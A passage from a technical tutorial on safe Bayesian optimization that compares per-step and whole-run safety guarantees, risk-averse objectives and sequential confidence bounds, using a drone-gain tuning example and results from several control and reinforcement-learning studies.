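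That calculation assumes that the underlying values are above the new threshold. SafeOpt ensures this only with probability 1 − δ, so the chance that it fails must be added to the chance that noise causes a bad outcome. With δ = 0.05, the chance of a bad outcome somewhere in the run could be as high as 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the engineer can allow 2.5% for a wrong band and 2.5% for noise that exceeds the margin, which raises the margin to 3.48σ.

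For the drone, this raises the threshold from 0 to 0.35. SafeOpt can now certify gains only up to 2.1, instead of 2.3. The gain of 2.2 has an underlying score of 0.39, which is above the threshold, but SafeOpt can't certify it because the score is 0.60 at 2.1 and could drop by 0.3 on the way to 2.2, to 0.30. The engineer loses two gains, both far from the best one at 1.4. In return, as long as the band is correct, the lowest underlying score she can encounter is 0.55, at a gain of 0.5. That is 5.5 standard deviations above zero, so the actual chance of a bad flight among 100 is at most about two in a million. The guarantee is much more conservative than necessary here because the Lipschitz rule adds its own margin.

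The seed must also meet the higher threshold. If the drone's only known gain had an underlying score of 0.3, that gain would be safe in the original sense, but the search could not begin.

### Objectives that penalise spread

A fixed margin assumes that the noise is the same at every setting. The noise often differs between settings, so two settings with the same underlying value can carry very different risks. Griffiths, Aldrick and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation*, give the example of a material that should keep its properties even when the fabrication process varies. Their method penalises settings whose measured outcomes vary widely.

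Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, developed this idea with a guarantee on how close the search gets to the best compromise. Their algorithm, RAHBO, maximizes

f(x) − α·ρ(x)²,

where ρ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise at x and α says how much the user dislikes variance. Since neither f nor ρ is known, RAHBO runs each setting several times. The average of the results informs one Gaussian process, for f, and their sample variance informs another, for ρ². It then picks the setting whose score would be highest if both were as favourable as their bands allow.

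In a simulation built from real measurements of the Swiss free-electron laser, an ordinary Bayesian optimizer tended to choose settings with noisier pulse energy. RAHBO chose settings with much lower variance and only slightly lower average energy.

This formula favors steady scores but sets no limit on bad outcomes. Suppose one drone gain has an underlying score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has 0.7 and 0.1. With α = 1, the first gets 0.75 and the second 0.69, so the first ranks higher, although 2.3% of its flights score below zero and practically none of the second's do. A large enough α would reverse the ranking, but nothing in the formula links α to the threshold. The right α also changes with the units of the score, as Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*.

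Che and colleagues tune the training of reinforcement learning programs, where identical settings can produce good or bad results. Their version of RAHBO stops repeating a setting once its most optimistic score is no better than the most pessimistic score of the best setting so far. It uses between 2 and 20 training runs per setting, and in their tests it generally found reliable settings with fewer runs than the original RAHBO.

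When a bad outcome does damage, repeating experiments also adds risk, because each repeat could produce a bad outcome. Testing 100 settings ten times each takes 1,000 experiments, which raises the required margin in the table from 3.28 to 3.88.

König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, combined RAHBO's objective with a safety limit and used exactly this number of experiments to tune a precision positioning axis for semiconductor manufacturing. They observed no violations. Their method accounts for varying noise in the performance measure, but it assumes constant noise in the safety measure and limits only the underlying value. In a simulated test, however, they counted a violation whenever the measured value crossed the limit. Their method's violation rate was 0.03%, compared with 7.9% for a constrained optimizer. This count can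 include settings whose underlying value was within the limit, which the method defines as safe.

### Limits on the spread and the tail

Variation can also go into the constraint itself. If the noise is normal with standard deviation ρ(x), requiring a good outcome with probability 1 − p means

f(x) ≥ h + z·ρ(x),

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability p. Noisier settings then need a larger margin.

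*Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Vlaswinkel, Antunes and Willems, 2025) applies a probability limit to a simulated engine that burns two fuels. Cylinder pressure varies from one combustion cycle to the next, but it must stay below 200 bar and not rise too quickly. The calibration program rejects a fuel setting if the predicted probability of breaking any limit exceeds 5%.

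That figure covers both the model's uncertainty and the variation between cycles. If the variation alone accounted for the full 5%, an engine at their speed of 1,200 revolutions per minute, or ten cycles a second, would break a limit every two seconds on average. The formula they print for the predicted variance also omits the variation of the next cycle and includes only the uncertainty about the average cycle. This variance therefore shrinks with more data, even though the engine varies as much as before.

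A probability limit also ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. Two drone gains might each fail in 1% of flights, one with scores around −0.05 and the other around −3, and the limit would treat them alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, distinguishes them by averaging over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 1%, it would be about −0.05 for one gain and −3 for the other. With normal noise, using CVaR only changes the size of the margin. Keeping the average of the worst 1% above the threshold takes a margin of 2.67 standard deviations, against 2.33 for letting at most 1% of outcomes fall below it. CVaR matters more when rare outcomes are much worse than a normal distribution would suggest. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) uses it as a constraint for choosing repeatedly among options with random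 rewards.

Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters*, make it the objective, and they separate the two kinds of noise explicitly. Their measured outcome is

y = f(x, w) + ε,

where w stands for changing conditions, such as how a patient responds, and ε is observation noise. Only w counts towards the risk. During the search, their algorithm chooses w as well as x, and it picks the conditions about which its models leave the most doubt. This protects whoever uses the final setting, but it does not keep the experiments safe, since the algorithm may deliberately test a setting under the conditions that harm it most.

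They also show how easily a model can miss the tail. In one of their examples, bad outcomes occur only in a narrow range of conditions. A Gaussian process with a suitably short kernel length detects that range, while one that assumes a much smoother function smooths over the bad outcomes and recommends a setting close to the worst available.

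## Safety at each step and how the risk adds up

A per-step guarantee limits the risk of each experiment taken by itself:

P( f(x_t) ≥ h ) ≥ 1 − α for each t.

A whole-run guarantee with failure probability δ implies a per-step guarantee with α = δ. For example, the seventh flight is safe in every run without an unsafe flight, so it is safe at least as often as the whole run. The reverse does not hold, because a run can fail at any step, so its failure probability can exceed that of each single step. For given per-step risks, this difference is smaller when unsafe flights tend to fall in the same runs.

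### A hundred steps at 5%

Suppose that each of 100 experiments is unsafe with a probability of exactly 5%.

| How the failures fall | Runs with a violation | Violations per failed run | Violations per run, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same runs | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Independently | 99.4% | 5.03 | 5 |
| As evenly as possible | 100% | 5 | 5 |

The figure for independent failures is 1 − 0.95^100. The last row assumes that failures overlap as little as possible. If twenty experiments each fail in a different 5% of runs, together they cover every run, so the other 80 can only fail in runs that already have a violation.

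In general, the chance of at least one violation is no smaller than the largest single-step risk and no larger than the sum of all of them:

P( at least one violation in T steps ) ≤ α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T.

This is the union bound, which holds because the sum counts every failed run at least once. The sum also counts a run with ten violations ten times, so the bound is loose when violations cluster in the same runs.

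The average number of violations is at most αT, even if failures at different steps are dependent, because averages always add. A whole-run guarantee with δ = 5% gives the same limit as a per-step guarantee with α = 5%, an average of at most five violations per 100-flight run, because every flight in a failed run may be unsafe.

### Why failures tend to share a run

All the steps of a run involve the same function. If a method fails on every flight with 5% of a factory's drones and never with the others, the risk per flight is 5% when averaged over all the drones, but only 5% of the runs fail.

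The steps also share most of their data, since the estimate after 51 flights uses the same measurements as the estimate after 50, plus one. If the engineer flies a single gain repeatedly and averages the scores, the errors in her averages after s and t flights have a correlation of √(s/t), which is 0.99 for 50 and 51 flights. If she computes a 95% interval after every flight, the interval misses the true score at least once in 100 flights in about 37% of runs, compared with 5% for a single interval and 99.4% for 100 independent intervals.

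Learning tends to reduce this clustering. An unsafe flight usually returns a low score, and a method that can withdraw its certificates then avoids that region. Engineers rarely know the net effect, so guarantees tend to rely on the union bound, which needs no assumption about dependence.

### Dividing up the failure probability

If the engineer knows that she will make at most T flights, she can set α = δ/T. For 100 flights and δ = 5%, each flight is allowed a risk of 0.05%. If the failures are independent, 4.9% of runs contain a violation, so the union bound of 5% is nearly exact. If the failures all occur in the same runs, only 0.05% of runs contain a violation, which is a hundredth of the risk she was willing to accept.

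The price is a wider band. Suppose that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that the method certifies a setting when its own lower limit is above the threshold. Given the data, the value of the next setting then has a normal distribution, so a risk of α requires the width multiplier that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. This is 1.64 for 5% and 3.29 for 0.05%. (The argument doesn't apply to a fixed f.)

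If she continues for another 100 flights with the same α, the total risk doubles to 10%. For a run with no fixed end, the risks have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A common schedule is

α_t = 6δ / (π²t²),

which adds up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Srinivas and colleagues used it in their proof for random functions.

| Flight | Risk, 100-flight split | Multiplier | Risk, endless schedule | Multiplier |
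|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 3.0% | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 0.030% | 3.43 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 0.00030% | 4.52 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0.0000030% | 5.42 |

The multiplier grows slowly because the tails of a normal distribution are so thin. Halving the risk at every flight would also add up to δ, but it would take a multiplier of 11.7 by flight 100. The schedule in the table has its own waste, since 61% of δ goes to the first flight, which uses the seed and is safe anyway. (For a fixed f, a proof based on supermartingales, random processes that never rise on average, covers all steps without adding them up.)

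These choices matter from the second flight on. After the drone's first flight, with its score of 1.2 at a gain of 1.0, the certified gains are as follows:

| Requirement | Multiplier for flight 2 | Certified gains |
|---|---|---|
| Each flight safe with probability 50% | 0 | 0.5 to 3.0 (all) |
| Each flight safe with probability 95% | 1.64 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 5% risk over an endless run | 2.43 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
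| 5% risk over 100 flights | 3.29 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The endless schedule allows more risk per flight than the 100-flight split up to flight 7 and less after that. Only the two per-step requirements allow the best gain, 1.4, on the second flight. The 50% requirement also allows all seven unsafe gains.

### When an optimistic limit is enough

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) deliberately aim only for safety at each step. They tune systems with hundreds or thousands of parameters, such as a 3,575-parameter controller for a simulated hand with 55 muscles. They consider cautious methods unworkable at this size. In their tests on functions with 1,000 inputs, SafeOpt never got beyond its initial points.

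Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, requires each tested setting to be safe with at least a chosen probability p. (They call this probability α, which here stands for the risk, 1 − p.) With a threshold of zero, a setting whose value has mean μ and standard deviation σ is safe with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. HdSafeBO admits the setting if

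μ + β·σ ≥ 0.

This is the same as μ/σ ≥ −β, so an admitted setting is safe with probability at least Φ(−β). For p = 95%, β has to be −1.64, and the rule compares the lower limit with the threshold, as a cautious method would. For p = 50%, β is zero and the estimate alone decides. Below 50%, β may be positive, and only the upper limit has to be above the threshold. Using this optimistic limit is legitimate only because the requirement allows most experiments to be unsafe.

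Wei and colleagues used β = 2 for their main-text results, which guarantees only a 2.3% probability of safety. The actual results were much better, largely because their search spaces contained many safe settings. In the tests with 1,000 inputs, 81% of HdSafeBO's samples were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for five other methods. But the safety threshold in those tests was −0.75, and if the random functions had mean zero and standard deviation 1, a setting picked at random would be safe 77% of the time. On that assumption, the other methods were about as safe as picking at random, and HdSafeBO was slightly safer. HdSafeBO also found clearly better settings than any of the other methods.

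They then used HdSafeBO on a paraplegic patient with electrodes implanted at the spinal cord, aiming to activate one muscle group at a time. After 132 initial trials with patterns from ordinary therapy, the team ran 504 more over a month, 441 of them with patterns HdSafeBO recommended. Control improved for seven of eight muscle groups. Three recommended patterns were unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though no pain or injury.

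Three unsafe choices in 441 is a rate of 0.7%, which is excellent for a method with such a weak safety guarantee at each step. But the month counts as a failure when judged as a whole run, because safety over a whole run requires every choice to be safe. Wei and colleagues had restricted the search to patterns that made clinical sense, and they warn that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on an unexplored problem.

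### "Per-iteration safety"

Tokmak and colleagues use a band that runs from the lowest to the highest of many randomly drawn functions. Their safety theorem, titled "Per-iteration safety", bounds the risk of each step separately. With their κ of 0.1% and ν of 10%, the next setting has up to about a 10.1% chance of being unsafe. Over 20 steps these risks add up to 202%, so the union bound gives no limit on the risk of the whole run. If failures were independent and each step had a 10% risk, 88% of runs would contain a violation.

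Their algorithm uses the schedule for endless runs, 6κ/(π²q²), but q counts attempts to check the band before a single experiment rather than experiments. In each attempt, the computer draws a batch of functions and counts how many touch the edge of the band anywhere. If too many do for the size of the batch, the band isn't reliable enough, and the computer tries again with a new batch. Each attempt is another chance to draw an unrepresentative batch, so the algorithm divides κ among the attempts. At the next experiment, q starts again at 1 with the full κ.

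The repeated attempts take much less computing than a simpler method that fixes the batch size in advance. In an example with 1,000 settings, the simpler method needs 21,338 functions, while the repeated procedure stopped with a batch of 674 after drawing 1,877 in total. Only 28 functions determined the final band.

For the union bound to limit the risk to 5% over 20 experiments, ν and κ would have to add up to at most 0.25% per step. With the simpler method, lowering ν from 10% to 0.2% takes about fifty times as many functions, or roughly a million in this example. The band would also widen, because the extremes of a million functions lie further apart than those of 21,338.

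The union bound also requires all the step risks to be probabilities under one consistent model, and separate assumptions at each step don't ensure that. Tokmak and colleagues assume at each step that the true function comes from the same distribution as the drawn functions, and they point out that this distribution generally differs from the one Bayes' rule would give.

They tuned a Furuta pendulum for 20 iterations without a violation. In this device, a motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pendulum at the end of the arm has to balance upright. Throughout each trial, the arm had to stay within 90 degrees of centre and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. The search started from one known safe pair of gains among 10,201, and the pendulum wobbled much less with the final pair than with the initial pair.

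If each of 20 steps had an independent 10% chance of failing, a run would have a 12% chance of being clean. So the true risk per step was probably lower, or else the failures all fall in the same runs, in which case 90% of runs would be clean even at a 10% risk per step. One run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Whole trajectories in control and reinforcement learning

Control engineers face the same choice when they use chance constraints, which cap the probability of breaking a limit. Separate chance constraints cap it at each moment of a trajectory, while a joint chance constraint caps it over the whole trajectory. Here a step is a moment within one drive or flight instead of a complete experiment, but the arithmetic is the same.

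Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, compared the two kinds of constraint in a simulated encounter between trucks. An automated truck and a human-driven one approach a crossing without traffic rules. The human either brakes or keeps going, and the automated truck would like to cross first. It plans seven steps ahead, and a violation means coming within 0.6 metres of the other truck. With a limit of 5%, 10,000 simulations gave these results:

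| Constraint | Runs with a violation | Violations per run, on average | Crossed first without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limit for each step | 4.94% | 0.162 | 50.0% |
| Joint limit | 1.72% | 0.050 | 47.6% |
| No violation, whatever the human does | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With separate limits, the union bound allows violations in up to 35% of runs. The actual share was 4.94% because violations clustered in the same runs. The average was 0.162 violations per run, or about 3.3 per failed run, because two trucks that get too close usually stay too close for several steps.

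The row for the joint limit shows how conservative the union bound is. The probability of at least one violation in a run is awkward to compute, so Börve and colleagues instead limit the average number of violations per run, which is never smaller than that probability. The average reached its limit of 0.05, but only 1.72% of runs contained a violation, about a third of the 5% allowed.

*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) avoids this loss by treating the whole trajectory of prediction errors as one object. Its simulated controller plans 15 steps ahead and must allow for errors in position and velocity. The usual method divides a risk of 5% among the 30 combinations of step and variable. Calafiore instead collects 2,500 complete error trajectories, scores each by its worst error, and chooses limits that contain all but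 100 of them, so a trajectory that is extreme at many steps counts only once.

As he varied the disturbances at different steps from unrelated to almost identical, the real risk under the usual method fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, so the method became unintentionally more conservative. Under Calafiore's method, the risk stayed between 3.9% and 4.7%, and the error limits were 17% to 45% tighter in total.

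Risk also adds up when the controller runs for longer, because it makes a new plan at every step. Calafiore limits the risk over T plans to T times the risk of one, whether or not the plans are independent. His longer simulations had 35 plans each, with a certified risk of 4.7% per plan. This puts the limit above 100%, although none of the 40 simulated runs had a violation. To avoid the factor T, he proposes a backup controller that keeps the system safe under every disturbance up to a known size.

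This method needs thousands of complete trajectories from the same conditions, so it is poorly suited to tuning a machine. The engineer has one drone and one run. She could simulate many runs on functions drawn from her prior and widen the band until only 5% of the runs fail, but the guarantee would hold only on average over such functions.

When several steps share a possible cause of failure, the sum can also count it once instead of at every step. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) considers a simulated car whose surroundings change from one episode to the next. A block of n steps fails with probability at most a + nq, where a is the chance of misjudging the episode's conditions, such as how aggressively others drive, and q is the chance at each step that the car overestimates its clearance. Tomashevskiy adds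 these bounds across blocks, so the total grows at most linearly with time. For example, if a = 1%, q = 0.1% and each block has ten steps, the probability of failure over 100 steps is at most 20%.

But the conditions are constant within an episode. If all 100 steps belong to one episode, misjudging the conditions is a single event, and counting it once lowers the limit to 1% + 100 × 0.1% = 11%. SafeOpt's whole-run argument counts only one failure event, an incorrect band, because every certificate depends on the band being correct.

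Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) add up risk at two levels in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, with updates that should keep each new controller within its safety limit. Within a trajectory of T + 1 moments, they allow each moment a risk of δ/(T + 1). The average number of unsafe moments is then at most δ, and so is the probability of at least one. The humanoid makes 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, so a 5% risk per episode would allow about 0.01% per moment.

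The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a controller fails in 1% of trajectories and spends 100 moments outside the limits in each of those, it averages one unsafe moment per trajectory. This is twenty times the allowance, even though 99% of its trajectories are safe. Mestres and colleagues use the sum anyway because learning tended to stall when each trajectory was only marked safe or unsafe as a whole.

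Mestres and colleagues use a union bound, which adds up the chance that each of K updates relies on bad estimates. If this chance is δ' for one update, the guarantee for all K holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ'. The union bound adds relatively few simulated trials per update, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ'. Spreading a total failure probability of 5% over 1,000 updates takes at most 2.6 times as many trials per update as allowing the full 5% for a single update. They acknowledge that their experiments used fewer trials than the theorem requires, and that the guarantee is loose compared with the safety they observed.

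### One crash or many small harms

The appropriate guarantee depends mostly on what happens after a violation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an airliner that crashes with an office that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C and can cool down again.

Suppose the first unsafe flight destroys the drone. If each flight has an independent 5% risk of being unsafe, the engineer is more likely than not to lose the drone by flight 14, and her chance of completing 100 flights is 0.6%. Knowing that each flight is 95% safe is nearly useless to her, because she needs to know how likely the drone is to survive the whole run.

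If an unsafe flight only wastes a battery charge, the losses add up, and ten bad flights cost ten times as much as one. The average number of violations is then the relevant quantity, and a per-step guarantee limits it directly. A whole-run guarantee is an odd fit, because it ignores how many charges a failed run wastes. (Other methods control the violation rate itself.)

Caution can also severely limit what a method achieves. SafeOpt learned nothing beyond its initial points in the tests with 1,000 inputs, and the truck that had to avoid a violation whatever the human did never crossed first. When violations do little harm and a safe method can't move beyond its initial points, requiring a run with no violations means giving up on the search.

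An optimizer may deliberately use a permitted risk of failure to improve its score. Schmid and colleagues simulate a delivery robot that has to reach its target safely with a probability of 60% while using little energy. The standard method sometimes abandons the delivery to save energy and takes a long, safe route the rest of the time. When they counted only the energy of successful deliveries, the robot stopped giving up deliberately, and the average energy per success fell from 21.8 to 19.7. This problem doesn't arise with SafeOpt, because it tries only settings that it has certified as safe. A rule that admits settings with a known 50% risk offers much less protection, particularly if the risky settings also have the best predicted scores.

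A single application can require both guarantees. In spinal stimulation, an unexpected leg kick is unpleasant but temporary, whereas tissue damage may be permanent. A therapist could accept a 1% risk of a kick in each trial, which allows about four kicks on average over 441 trials, but still require the risk of any tissue damage during the entire treatment to stay below a small δ.

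## Making one confidence band hold at every step

The whole-run guarantee depends on the confidence band being correct at every setting and every step, all at once. To prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ, it helps to start with one setting that the engineer measures repeatedly.

### Looking again after every flight

Suppose she flies the drone at one gain t times and averages the scores. If the noise is normal with standard deviation R, the ordinary 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96·R/√t. Let S_t = n_1 + … + n_t be the summed noise. The interval contains the true score exactly when

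|S_t| ≤ 1.96·R·√t.

If she recomputes the interval after every flight, the share of runs with at least one miss grows from the earlier 37% for 100 flights to just over half for 1,000. In an endless run, a miss has probability 1 because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, |S_t| comes arbitrarily close to R·√(2t·ln ln t) infinitely often. The factor √(2·ln ln t) grows extremely slowly but without limit, so it eventually passes any fixed multiplier, including 1.96 and, later, the larger one used for a 99.9999% interval.

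We can see why without the theorem. After 100 flights, the first flight has almost no effect on the average, and after 10,000 flights, the first 100 have little effect. Checks spaced this far apart are therefore nearly independent. Each has a 5% chance of a miss, and an endless run contains infinitely many such checks, so a miss is bound to happen eventually.

Clinical trials have the same problem when a committee reviews the data as patients are treated. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 interim looks and a 2.5% target for the chance of approving a useless treatment. Rules that ignored the repeated looks had error rates of 13% to 15%.

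### A bet on the noise

The remedy starts with an imaginary gambler who bets that the noise will be positive. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and picks a stake θ > 0. Measurement t multiplies the capital by exp(θ·n_t − θ²R²/2), so after t measurements it is

M_t = exp(θ·S_t − θ²R²·t/2).

For normal noise, the average of exp(θ·n_t) is exactly exp(θ²R²/2), so each factor averages 1 and the game is fair. Sub-Gaussian noise with scale R is defined as noise whose average is at most this value, for every θ and whatever happened earlier. The game is then fair or unfavourable, so M_t is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its present value.

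Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler gets rich. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, then

P( M_t ≥ 1/δ for some t ) ≤ δ.

To prove this, suppose the gambler quits as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ. No quitting rule can turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the final capital averages at most 1. If the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability p, the average is at least p/δ, so p ≤ δ. Sokolova and Sokolov note that Jean Ville published the result in 1939, several years before Abraham Wald's sequential test.

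For one fixed t, Markov's inequality gives the bound δ. Ville's inequality gives the same bound for all t simultaneously, so δ doesn't have to be divided among the steps.

The engineer can't watch this capital grow, because she never sees the noise on its own. It exists only in the proof, where "the capital stays below 1/δ" translates into a limit on S_t:

S_t < ln(1/δ)/θ + θR²·t/2 for all t.

This limit is a straight line in t, and with a single stake it is loose for most of the run. Take R = 1 and two gamblers, one betting on positive noise and one on negative, each with a 2.5% chance of success. If the stake is chosen to give the tightest limit at t = 100, the average is accurate to ±0.27 after 100 measurements. The limit is ±13.7 after one measurement and still ±0.137 after 10,000, because dividing the line by t leaves its constant slope.

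### Spreading the stakes

The gambler can avoid choosing a stake by dividing the initial capital among all of them. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. If the stakes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(ρR²), where ρ is a positive number fixed in advance, the integral has a closed form:

√(ρ/(t + ρ)) · exp( S_t² / (2R²(t + ρ)) ).

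The total stays below 1/δ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for S_t gives

|S_t| ≤ R·√( (t + ρ)·( ln((t + ρ)/ρ) + 2·ln(1/δ) ) ) for all t at once.

The limit covers both signs of the noise because half the stakes are negative. With R = ρ = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 100, the limit on the average is ±0.33, compared with ±0.20 for a single planned look. The table also includes the union bound for normal noise, using the endless schedule 6δ/(π²t²).

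| Measurements | One planned look | Union bound over all looks | Mixed stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.17 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.114 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.039 |

The mixed stakes give a narrower band than the union bound from the fourth measurement on. The union bound does not account for the data that successive looks share, whereas Ville's inequality applies to the whole path. A larger ρ would narrow the band late in the run and widen it at the start.

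A method that allows looks at any time can still miss more real effects than one that follows a plan fixed in advance. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial, a conventional design for exactly 20 looks detected a working treatment 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a betting method. The betting method did better when they monitored continuously.

### From one setting to a whole function

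With many gains, a measurement at one also shifts the estimates at others, so there is no single average to follow. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) splits the error of the Gaussian process estimate into two parts and bounds each by a multiple of the model's standard deviation.

The first part comes from the model's starting mean of zero, not from noise. The model pulls every estimate towards zero, and if the RKHS norm of f is at most B, the pull at x is at most B·σ_t(x).

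The second part is the noise that has leaked into the estimate. Write n for the list of the t noise terms. With λ as the noise parameter of the regression, the same λ as in the formulas for μ_t and σ_t, the leaked noise at x is at most

σ_t(x)·√(Q_t/λ), where Q_t = nᵀ K_t (K_t + λI)⁻¹ n.

Q_t does not depend on x, so this one random number bounds the noise error at all 26 gains, or at a continuum of gains. We therefore don't need to divide δ among them.

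To limit Q_t, the gambler now lets the stake depend on the setting. For a function g, the stake on experiment s is g(x_s), and the capital is

exp( Σ g(x_s)·n_s − (R²/2)·Σ g(x_s)² ).

This is a supermartingale for every fixed g. The gambler then divides the capital among all functions g, in the proportions of a Gaussian process with covariance k/(λR²). This Gaussian process describes only the bets, and f remains a fixed function. The total capital comes to

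det(I + K_t/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( Q_t/(2R²) ),

where det is the determinant. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Q_t ≤ R²·( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ) ) for all t.

Adding the two parts gives the width multiplier:

β_t = B + (R/√λ)·√( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ) ).

With this β_t, the band μ_t(x) ± β_t·σ_t(x) contains f(x) for all settings and all steps simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ.

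The formula should agree with the earlier one when there is only one setting, and it does. If k(x, x) = 1 and all t measurements are at x, the determinant is (t + λ)/λ and the standard deviation is √(λ/(t + λ)). The noise part of the band becomes

R·√( ( ln((t + λ)/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ) ) / (t + λ) ),

which is the limit on |S_t| from before, with ρ = λ, divided by t + λ. (The estimate is the summed outcomes divided by t + λ, not by t.) This division also causes the pull, which is exactly f(x)·λ/(t + λ). The formula allows for B·√(λ/(t + λ)), which with λ = 1 and t = 100 is at least ten times too much. So the B in β_t can be quite wasteful even when the engineer knows the norm exactly.

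### The drone with a proved multiplier

The drone's example used a multiplier of 2 for illustration. With B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first flight gives a determinant of 101 and

β_1 = 2 + √(4.62 + 5.99) = 5.26.

The lower limit at the seed falls from 0.99 to 0.67. With L = 3, the new limit certifies five gains, from 0.8 to 1.2, instead of seven, from 0.7 to 1.3.

From then on, the multiplier grows with how much the engineer learns. Each experiment adds ln(1 + σ²/λ) to the logarithm of the determinant, where σ is the model's standard deviation at the new setting just before the experiment. A second flight at a gain of 1.0 adds 0.69 and raises the multiplier to 5.36, while one at 1.2, where the model is less certain, adds 2.26 and raises it to 5.59. In both cases, σ_t near the tested gain shrinks much faster than the multiplier grows, so the band there still narrows.

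Readers who copy the formula should check where the square root goes. In Fiedler and colleagues' equation 7, the determinant appears to lack a square root, which doubles its logarithm. Their next line has the right form. The error doesn't compromise safety, since it only raises the drone's noise term from 3.26 to 3.90. A corollary in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) also misplaces the root, but there the error makes the noise term too small. It replaces 2·ln(1/δ) with ln(1/δ), so an engineer who entered δ = 5% would have proof only that the failure probability is at most √0.05, or about 22%. The theorem behind the corollary has the root in the right place.

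### How the multiplier came down

When Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt in 2015, they used the multiplier that Srinivas and colleagues had proved for fixed functions:

√( 2B² + 300·γ_{t−1}·ln³(t/δ) ).

Here γ_t, the maximum information gain, is the largest value of ½·ln det(I + K_t/λ) over all choices of t settings. It measures how much t measurements could reveal about f if f were drawn from the Gaussian process. The proof also required a known upper bound on the noise.

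Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced this with

B + R·√( 2·(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

which allows any sub-Gaussian noise. To see the difference, take one setting with 99 measurements, B = R = λ = 1 and δ = 5%, so that the model's standard deviation is 0.1.

| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | Band around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 551 | ±55 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 4.55 | ±0.46 |
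| Formula with the determinant | 4.26 | ±0.43 |

The norm bound B already confines f to between −1 and 1, so a band of ±55 is correct but adds no information. With the first multiplier, it would take about 20 million measurements to get a band narrower than the range B already gives. SafeOpt's original theorem therefore held for a version of the algorithm that was unusable in practice. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, all implementations of SafeOpt and its variants used heuristic multipliers instead.

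The best of the three formulas is also older than the second. Whitehouse and colleagues trace it to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis, which extended a bound for linear functions to infinitely many dimensions. Researchers working on Gaussian process optimization largely overlooked it. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) independently derived a version that Whitehouse and colleagues call strictly weaker.

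Whitehouse and colleagues extend the usual averaging over stakes to infinite dimensions by applying the finite-dimensional result to the first N coordinates of the function space and letting N grow. The capital for N coordinates converges to the full capital, and the limit is still a supermartingale. This is simpler than the "double mixture" over both functions and sequences of numbers that Chowdhury and Gopalan used, believing that the usual averaging failed in infinite dimensions. For the drone, the finite-dimensional result is enough, because a function on 26 gains is a list of 26 numbers.

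The older determinant formula is also more flexible, because it holds for any λ > 0 fixed in advance, and λ = R² is a natural choice. Chowdhury and Gopalan state their formula for a kernel of at most 1 and λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the length of the run, so the user has to fix T beforehand. With λ close to 1, the drone's model would give too little weight to a fairly precise flight score. After the first flight, the estimate at the seed would be 0.6 and the lower limit about −1.0. If the scores averaged 1.15, the engineer would need about nine flights at the seed to certify a single neighbour, though she could avoid this by rescaling the kernel.

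*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) gives a newer bound that reduces the part of the band that comes from noise. It uses the variance of the noise at each setting as well as an upper limit on the noise's size. This helps when the noise is nearly always small but could occasionally be large, because a bound based on the limit alone treats every measurement as if its noise were that large.

### What adaptive choice does and does not cost

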